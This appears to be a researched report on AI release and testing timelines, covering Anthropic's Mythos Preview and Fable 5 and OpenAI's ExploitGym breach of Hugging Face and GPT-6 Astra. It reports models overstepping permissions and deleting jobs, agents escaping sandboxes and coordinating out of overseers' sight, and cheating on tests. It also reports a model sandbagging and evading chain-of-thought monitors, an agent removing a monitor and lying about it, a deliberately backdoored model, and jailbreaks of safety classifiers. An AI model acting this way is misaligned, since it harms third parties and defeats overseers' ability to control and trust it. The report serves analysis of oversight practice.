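Even a longer audit can miss misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on the danger of Mythos Preview acting against the company's interests, describes an exercise in which researchers deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this behaviour, although the system that monitors everyday use did. More days of the same audit might not have helped, because the auditors had not created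 the situation that triggered the behaviour.

### Internal use as a second test

Anthropic learned about the failures because it was monitoring its staff's use of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 read much of the model's output and flagged suspicious actions, a second stage removed likely false alarms, and researchers examined about 50 of the remaining cases a week. Like OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex, this system detected problems only after they had happened.

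It also had gaps. The METR employee who tested it in March tried ten kinds of attack, and the version from the early weeks of internal use reliably withstood only about half of them. A later version withstood about three quarters, but both almost always missed the best attack. The first stage flagged two incidents in which the model deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage, which concentrated on more dangerous behaviour, did not pass either on to researchers.

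There is a good argument for allowing monitored use early. A model cannot correctly recognise real work as a test, so Anthropic treats pilot use as its main protection against a model that behaves well only when it is being evaluated. Real work is also more varied than the tests a small team can invent in a day. If Anthropic had delayed internal use by another month, it might have discovered these failures a month later.

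The argument depends on how much damage the model can do before someone notices. Staff can rerun a deleted evaluation but cannot take back confidential material that strangers have copied. Developers can reduce this risk by starting with tasks that give the model few permissions and no access to valuable systems. After the review, Anthropic expanded Mythos Preview from a small test group to much wider use.

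In response to these discoveries, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions, deleting things carelessly or doing more than the user had asked. Some tasks began after a mistake had happened, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. The tasks did not copy the original incidents, which makes it more likely that later improvements reflect a general change in behaviour. Anthropic has not seen the final version behave as badly, although that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

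The six weeks before the restricted release therefore gave time to fix problems that could have affected outside partners, but did not protect Anthropic's own staff in the same way. Some external pilot users also had early versions, though they reported no serious incidents.

### The case for testing before internal use

METR had warned about this a year earlier, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). A powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, but developers' safety policies treated models much like cars, which are crash-tested before sale because the main danger is to the people who will use them. METR described three ways a model could cause harm before release.

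The first is theft. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, argues that internal models may be far ahead of public ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them attractive to foreign governments. Testing a model before internal use does not remove this danger, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. METR points out that a developer can end internal use or withdraw a public model, but the finished weights remain after training stops. Tests can show how much security a model needs, but to protect against theft, the developer has to run them during training or forecast the model's abilities before training starts.

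Employees could also misuse a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that testers often work with versions that lack the usual safeguards. An employee may therefore have access to a more dangerous model than the public ever will. A waiting period keeps most staff away from the model but not the people who test it. Anthropic's 24-hour review addressed only part of this problem, because it examined what the model would do under pressure from security specialists. Developers also need to control who can use the unprotected versions and record what those users do.

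METR's last concern was that a model might itself act against the company's wishes, by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Testing before internal use can help most directly with this risk, because the model doesn't yet have access to real systems. The incidents with Mythos Preview were milder than those METR described, but they show that a model can get around restrictions during ordinary internal work. There was more serious evidence from OpenAI's models that summer.

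METR wanted to keep tests before public release, which still protect against misuse by customers. It also asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor this use, and tell the public how they make decisions about it. Anthropic's review partly met the request for testing before internal use. It came before widespread use, but it concentrated on alignment and the ability to evade safeguards, not on the full range of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the details only in the system card, after six weeks of internal use.

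### Whether later models waited longer

Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, with trial runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools that staff use, but it did not promise to allow more than 24 hours for it.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The CNA report does not name the model or give the length of the delay. This one delay does not establish that Anthropic now reviews every model for longer than a day.

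OpenAI's safety review before internal use, which it described the same month, has no published minimum length either. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. These measures make a short review less risky because they limit what the model can do before and after it.

### A minimum wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps improve future ones is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei would prefer a longer wait but thinks even this one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

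A proposal by Anna Wang, also from November 2026, covers internal use more broadly. It would set a minimum wait of 10 to 90 days, except in emergencies.

To see what a developer could gain from such a wait, suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 long work sessions, and a test group can run and check 500 realistic sessions a day. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is as follows.

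| Length of the wait | Sessions checked | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 5% |
| 10 days | 5,000 | 39% |
| 14 days | 7,000 | 50% |
| 60 days | 30,000 | 95% |
| 90 days | 45,000 | 99% |

The rate is plausible. In its monitoring, Anthropic found attempts by Mythos Preview to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, though an output is much shorter than a work session. The number of days matters less than what testers do in that time. Testers who could check 5,000 sessions a day would need only six days to reach 95%, but they would learn nothing by leaving the model unused for 90 days. A minimum wait should therefore come with a minimum amount of testing, and developers would still need time afterwards to fix the problems testers find.

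Any such rule also has to define when the wait begins. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but its staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview while the company was still changing how it trained the model. A rule that starts the wait at the end of training also has to block these early versions, or staff could use them before the wait begins. The developer will also keep producing new versions. If each one restarts the 14-day wait and a new one appears every ten days, staff may never get to use the latest version. If new versions don't restart the wait, staff may end up using one that differs considerably from the one tested.

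Anthropic's wait exempts alignment, safety and security work, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. A narrow rule like this addresses the fear of runaway self-improvement while letting safety researchers study the model. It would not have prevented many of the incidents with Mythos Preview, because a model can also search for passwords or delete other people's jobs during safety research. A rule to prevent such incidents would have to restrict the model's access to internal systems, whatever the purpose of the work.

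Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. If staff use a new model to make another model follow instructions more reliably, the work may make that model both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which category a project belongs to. It compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless software enforces them. Anthropic could use software to block the model from certain projects and let an outside evaluator inspect the records. In October, it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which might make such inspections possible.

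An emergency exception to the wait raises a similar problem. A company under attack might urgently need a new model to find and repair flaws in its own systems, and Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at this. But if the company alone decides what counts as an emergency, it could also end the wait because a competitor is about to overtake it. An outside body could approve exceptions, but it would have to answer within hours to be useful. It would also need to limit what the company may do with the model, so that the company could not use an exception granted for network repairs to resume all its research.

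### The gap between internal and public models

Testing a model before public release may not offer the same protection as testing it before internal use. In July 2026, *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the blog AI Futures Notes, argued that delaying only the public release can make the world less safe. The blog is associated with the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional account of AI development getting out of control. The essay's author calls the conclusion tentative.

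The argument starts with a way an AI model could eventually take control from people. A company uses a model internally to automate AI research, and this model helps build a more capable one. If the first model is misaligned, it can pass its goals to its successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, influence the release decision or escape. People would have a better chance of stopping this process before the first model starts doing the research.

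A long delay before public release does nothing about this first step, and it causes other problems. Outside researchers cannot study the best models, governments and the public underestimate how far AI has advanced, and a few people inside the company have abilities that nobody else has. The author therefore recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows down internal use and development. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the author even suggests releasing them publicly before using them for that research.

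Suppose a company starts using a model internally on day 0 and releases it on day 100. Delaying only the release by 30 days increases the gap between internal use and release from 100 to 130 days. Delaying only internal use by 30 days reduces the gap to 70 days, and delaying both by 30 days leaves it at 100. In each case, the difference in ability between internal and public models could still grow if internal models speed up the company's research.

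The argument is weaker when applied to misuse. A cyberattacker can use a model on the day it becomes public, while software companies may need weeks to repair the flaws it finds. The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but thinks its effect is unclear over one to five years and probably harmful in the longer run, because wider access helps society prepare. One counterargument in the essay is that developers could give defenders a lasting advantage by permanently keeping their best models from the public. The author thinks this would be expensive and require discipline, and that society could be unprepared for a sudden release after a long delay.

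Mythos Preview is a difficult case for the essay. By the essay's reasoning, the model should have been released soon after training, because models at this level pose little risk of a global catastrophe. That risk may be small, but attacks on hospitals or banks can still do great harm. In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, although the network had no active defenders. Giving only defenders access to a model with such abilities for a few months could prevent real damage.

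The restricted release also closed part of the gap. The essay's objection that a release to selected partners provides few of the benefits of a public one is convincing for public awareness and independent research. It is less convincing for software flaws, because fairly few organisations maintain the programs that most people use, and their fixes protect everyone who installs them.

Early access helps defenders less in biology, because they cannot repair a human body the way they repair software. The author suggests that attackers may have a greater advantage there, but that refusals can block dangerous help without hindering defenders as much. A developer that has reliable biological safeguards and can withhold a model's cyber abilities could therefore release the model earlier than those abilities would otherwise allow.

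Another drawback of public release, and possibly the largest according to the essay, is that other developers can use the new model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers. If a company released its model at once but waited 14 days before using it for such research itself, it would give its competitors a head start. To avoid this, the company would have to block these uses for customers as well, or persuade its competitors to accept the same wait.

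Companies also have a commercial reason to keep delays to internal use shorter than the author would like. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic could still use the model for its own work during those months, but a wait before internal use would take away this benefit too.

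## Claude Fable 5: a safeguard repaired after release

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in Mythos Preview's class. Three days later it switched the model off for everyone because the US government had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, the government tested it, and users got the model back on July 1.

Fable 5 differs from Claude Mythos 5 only in its safeguards; the underlying model is the same. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These classifiers matter because the underlying model is much better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in the system card that, in a test on known flaws in the Firefox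 browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also saved time by making the safeguards broad, since a classifier that blocks most requests on a subject takes less work than one that can tell attackers from defenders. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gave speed as the reason for this approach. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

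### What testers had found by the launch

The testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, and none of them found one before the release. In a public competition to attack Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took roughly 1,000 hours, and succeeded on two of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, all unsuccessful. Participants in both competitions had no API access for automated attacks and could not rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

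Britain's AISI came closest. Within a few hours of getting the launch version of the safeguards, its testers obtained answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI described these results as interim and its testing window as compressed, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window".

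Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI had reported on two days and a few hours of testing, so this expectation was largely untested at launch. AISI warned that its times did not measure the safeguards' strength, because it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks. Even so, when an evaluator is still making progress at the deadline, the developer should expect it to get further with more time. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI had no window to test the successor, Mythos 5.1, before release.

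### From Amazon's report to the suspension

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information that the safeguards were supposed to withhold, according to a Politico report cited in the Financial Express article *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, and also sells competing models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary that evening, according to aicentral's newsletter article *Investor and Informant*.

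Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Someone close to Anthropic told Fortune that officials had set a 90-minute deadline without warning and had not previously mentioned any national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of the talks.

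The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. This export control barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

As a result, the suspension affected many more people than the order named. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, even though a way around the cyber safeguards made no difference to that model, because Anthropic had deliberately lifted them. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, more than 100 companies and agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on June 30.

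### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The administration justified its order by citing the danger that hostile actors could get around the safeguards in the same way. According to Semafor, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said that nobody in the White House had raised this with the company.

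Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only allowed routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a safety margin around dangerous requests. It argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow bypasses, developers could hardly release any new ones.

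Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security and apparently the only outsider who had read Amazon's paper, agreed. She said the researchers had used code with published flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves, and that they needed several manual steps to get their result. She thought this should never have led to an export control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted her in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and called the alleged jailbreak fake. He still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials asked, because a government claiming an emergency needs some deference.

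The evidence favours Anthropic on what the researchers demonstrated, but it is weaker on what else the method could have done. A flaw that every model can find is too easy to show whether Fable 5 would also have revealed one that only it could find. Anthropic stated that the method exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5, but it did not describe a test on harder code. On June 12 officials knew that one safeguard had failed and that the model was unusually good at attacks. This could justify a short suspension while someone ran the harder test, but it is a poor justification for 18 days, because experts could probably have run that test in much less time.

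### Whether more testing would have found it

Nobody has said when Amazon's researchers began. If they started on launch day, they found the problem within two days, whereas Anthropic's testers had spent thousands of hours in total without reporting it. The amount of time spent testing is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The testers probably missed Amazon's method because of what they were looking for. Anthropic gave most of them a list of attacks to complete, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or taking over a system. Getting the model to point out a simple flaw in a piece of code did not complete an attack. However, one company, ALICE, reported that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, and Amazon's method worked on a borderline request.

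Testers could plausibly have found the bypass by spending a few days on borderline requests, but probably not by spending another week on the same list. Finding it might not have changed the release, because Anthropic considers such requests low-risk and intends to allow many of them. The government evidently disagreed, and the two could have discovered this before June 9. According to aicentral, Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to its safeguards as well as its models.

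Extra time would more likely have helped with the attack AISI was developing, which was potentially much more serious, since AISI already had a method and an idea of how to extend it. Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, so the extra time might also have shown that the safeguards held.

### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier that detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI, the US testing institute, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

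A 99% block rate does not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would resemble one another, and a long series of blocked requests would attract attention. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, which business customers had not previously had to accept.

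The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many, but the number can be large even for an accurate classifier. Suppose 100 out of a million coding sessions involve the forbidden technique, and the classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would stop 99 attempts and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate sessions. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged users get a lower-quality answer from Opus 4.8. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

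Anthropic had to retest the new safeguard before relying on it. Repeating the reported technique is easy, but testers also need to measure how much legitimate work the classifier interrupts and to try variations, because a blocked attacker will reword the request. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. To find other bypasses, Anthropic relied partly on outsiders and opened a programme through which security researchers can report them. The following month it loosened the safeguards somewhat, allowing Claude Opus 5 to do some work on vulnerabilities in source code that Fable 5 would have refused.

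### Repairs from hours to months

Anthropic used several kinds of repair on this model, and they differed greatly in speed.

| Repair | Time taken | Price | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw access | Hours | Every affected user loses the model | Nothing in the model, but the flaw is still there |
| Change how an existing safeguard responds | Two days or less | Depends on the change | The changed response |
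| Train a new classifier | At most 18 days, including tests and talks with the government | More harmless requests blocked | The reported bypass, variations and harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Left to future models | Staff time and computing power; other behaviour may change | Safeguards and some of the model's abilities |

The two-day change was to a different safeguard, which stops people from using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. By June 11, Anthropic had altered it to send flagged requests to an Opus model.

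Training the classifier took at most 18 days, though Anthropic did not say exactly how long. Those 18 days included 12 weekdays, close to the ten working days needed for repair in the hypothetical 15-day schedule. If Anthropic had learned of the problem two and a half weeks before launch, it might have released the repaired model on time. Instead, it learned of the problem after launch, when people had already built the model into their work, and they lost access to it without notice.

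Retraining was the slowest option. The system card reports that the model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this by adding standing instructions to its own app, and left correcting it through training to future releases. Such instructions are quick to write, but they too have drawbacks. In tests on a broad range of subjects, Fable 5 with the app's instructions gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests, down from 3.1% without them, but refused 0.49% of harmless requests, up from 0.01%. Developers who use the model through the API do not get these instructions, whereas a correction in training would reach everyone.

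Faster repairs can give a developer time to make slower ones. The developer can withdraw a model within hours, restore it with a crude classifier some days later, and then improve the classifier or retrain the model while people use it. This works only if each quick repair contains the problem and someone returns to the slow repair once the problem is less urgent.

### A proposed scale for bypasses

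Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common standard for the severity of a jailbreak. In early July it published a draft scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four criteria and add up the points:

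- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth: how many different attacks it works for;
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They may raise it if, for example, no quick repair exists. A bypass that only retraining can fix may therefore rank above an equally harmful one that a classifier can block.

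If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is scored CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects it, so the same bypass would score CJS-0.

By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would presumably be rated CJS-0, which favors the company that lost 18 days of business over it. The approach is still sensible, since blocking one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another. But the scale would not have settled the argument on June 12, because someone first has to compare the model with weaker ones. Developers and governments could save time by agreeing in advance which models to use for the comparison. They could also assign a high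 provisional level until the comparison is finished, much as developers apply safeguards when tests cannot rule out a danger. The draft sets no deadlines for repairs, although Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe bypasses.

### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could make these repairs because Fable 5 runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Every request passes through the model's safeguards, so a new classifier applies to all users as soon as it is switched on. Anthropic can also cut off access and search stored traffic for people who used the bypass before the repair.

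A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of this. Anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see requests or shut anything off. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to install it. If the safeguard is a separate classifier, they can run the model without it. Companies that host the model for others can add their own protections, but these affect only their own customers. As aicentral points out, a government order cannot withdraw open-weight models either.

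Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's comparison. Moonshot released the coding version of the model under a permissive licence within about a day of Fable 5's suspension. Anyone could then download a close relative of a model that had found the same flaws, while Anthropic's customers waited.

The developer of a hosted model can therefore still repair its safeguards after release, although harm may occur before the repair. Once a model's weights are published, this is no longer possible, so the developer needs to finish the tests, the repair and the retest beforehand, and should allow for better attacks and tools that appear years later. One way to gain evidence first is to offer the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights.

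Some mistakes can't be reversed even when the developer hosts the model. Withdrawing Fable 5 could not erase the answers it had given during its three days online, including any that competitors had collected to train their own models. Anthropic also thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it does not believe such states currently prioritize this. Suspending the model or adding a new classifier would not affect a stolen copy.

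## OpenAI from July to September 2026: an attack during testing, pauses and a shelved release

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI safety test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was OpenAI's most serious incident of the year, and it happened earlier in a model's life than the bypass of Fable 5, which came to light after Anthropic had released the model. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice, released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions and given up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

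### How long the attack went unexplained

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs it without the classifiers that protect its public products, to measure the most a model can do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the agents expected to find solutions to their test tasks at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol had also cheated in METR's earlier tests, but this time the cheating reached another company's live systems.

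| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links them to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports all work with this family of research models shut down | 12 |
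| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint | 18 |

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but didn't know whose agent it was.

The agents meanwhile kept running at OpenAI. On July 19, some of them gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's research systems, which set off the alert. One group ran on a model from the same family as Astra, although OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the activity on its systems to that attack the next day, when it compared its findings with Hugging Face's.

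### Two weeks of warnings

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. A team inside the company noticed around that time.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet.

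OpenAI had 14 days between the June alert and the attack, longer than it had between METR's results and the release of the o1 models or GPT-5, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the failure. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. The two-day repair in July also fixed the known weaknesses without showing that the environment was secure, so the agents' later actions in effect served as the retest.

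All three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, came on weekends, as did most of the attack. OpenAI does not blame the delay on this, but agents keep running on weekends, when the people who can stop them may be off work. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts.

### Safeguards that have to exist before the test

In July, the dangerous-capability evaluation was itself the dangerous use of the model, though developers usually think of such evaluations as taking place before a model can do harm. The testers had given a capable model tools, a hacking task and plenty of time, and had removed the protections that customers' versions have.

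The classifiers have to be off during such a test. But isolating the model from the internet, monitoring it from outside and having a reliable way to stop a run do not make it worse at its assigned task. A developer can put these safeguards in place before the first run, and has to if it cannot rule out that the model is dangerous.

More testing also means more exposure. In the earlier example of a minimum wait, testers had a 50% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions if they checked 7,000 sessions. If nothing contains the model, they have the same 50% chance of causing the harm they are looking for. With containment, the risk in each session is:

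**Chance of harm = chance of misbehaviour × chance that containment fails**

If containment fails in one case out of 100, the chance of harm over the 7,000 sessions falls to about 0.7%, while the chance of discovering the behaviour stays at 50%. This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, but OpenAI's were not. Its agents passed on what they had learned, so one agent's success made the next one's more likely.

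Longer runs are riskier as well. OpenAI found that the more reasoning it allowed an agent, the more likely the agent was to probe its surroundings and join the others' exchange of messages. Very hard tasks had a similar effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Some of the 198 may be impossible, as ExploitGym had warned.

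Removing the unsolved tasks would make the test safer but also less informative. Astra solved some of the hardest tasks honestly when OpenAI later tested it, an improvement that a test without those tasks might have missed. Developers can at least check for broken tasks beforehand and give the hardest tasks only to agents under the closest supervision.

Once the agents could run their own commands inside Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Its new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says, with hindsight, that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert alone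 had not been enough on June 27, so the rule that staff must pause when in doubt may matter more than the faster alert.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers. The incident also delayed testing, because OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and then had to decide for each kind of research work whether it could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems, and safety and alignment work had priority.

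### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from suspicion to release

OpenAI was still making these repairs when a separate concern arose about its next model, Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and it told the US government that the release would be delayed, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

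| Date | Finding or decision | Days since August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level and begins to monitor all use of Astra with tools | 0 |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning; its largest planned run is still on hold | 11 |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the largest run | 21 |
| September 1 | OpenAI declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release | 25 |
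| September 3 | OpenAI begins the release, with restricted cyber functions | 27 |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, but it gave no exact dates. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest run, for future versions of Astra, was on hold for longer, until new security requirements were in place.

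OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into working attacks.

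The safeguard work ran in parallel and took at most 27 days, counted from the announcement to the release, or 45 days counted from July 20, when OpenAI began to contain its agents. OpenAI doesn't say how it divided this time between deliberation, repair and retesting. The 27 days include 19 working days, almost twice the ten in the hypothetical schedule for deliberation, safeguard work and a retest. OpenAI got this time by postponing the release. The schedules of its earlier models had mostly left three to six days.

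By September 1, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a honeypot from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

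### What OpenAI decided before it knew

OpenAI made its first important decision based on incomplete evidence on August 7, when it applied stricter controls to Astra as a precaution. This worked well because OpenAI spent the following weeks preparing for a Critical finding, so few sudden changes were needed when that finding came on September 1. If Astra had been found to be below Critical, the company would have lost some weeks of development.

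OpenAI's framework would have required a halt for a Critical model without specified safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI had not yet classified Astra, and it only slowed the work. Jobs that met the new requirements continued and the rest waited. This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty if the requirements are strict enough, but only OpenAI could judge whether they were.

The decision to release the model is harder to defend. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient and that a new round of attacks on them was under way. Two days later, it began the release and reported that it had carried out new rounds. If the attackers had found a serious weakness, OpenAI would have had to fix it within two days or postpone the launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company had declined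 to name a release date, which at least left it free to postpone. This had a drawback for outsiders, who learned only two days before the launch that the model was Critical.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness in one of its protections, the monitors that read the model's chain of thought and stop actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol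 to violate security and safety restrictions overall. That comparison depends on the alignment tests, which are also less reliable when a model can hide its reasoning.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should also consider the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. The caution applies directly to the honeypot in which Astra never misbehaved. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays a report by The Verge, a disclosure reported on October 21 involved an Astra agent that removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it. The account is second-hand and does not say when this happened, but it describes the kind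 of behaviour that the September tests had not shown.

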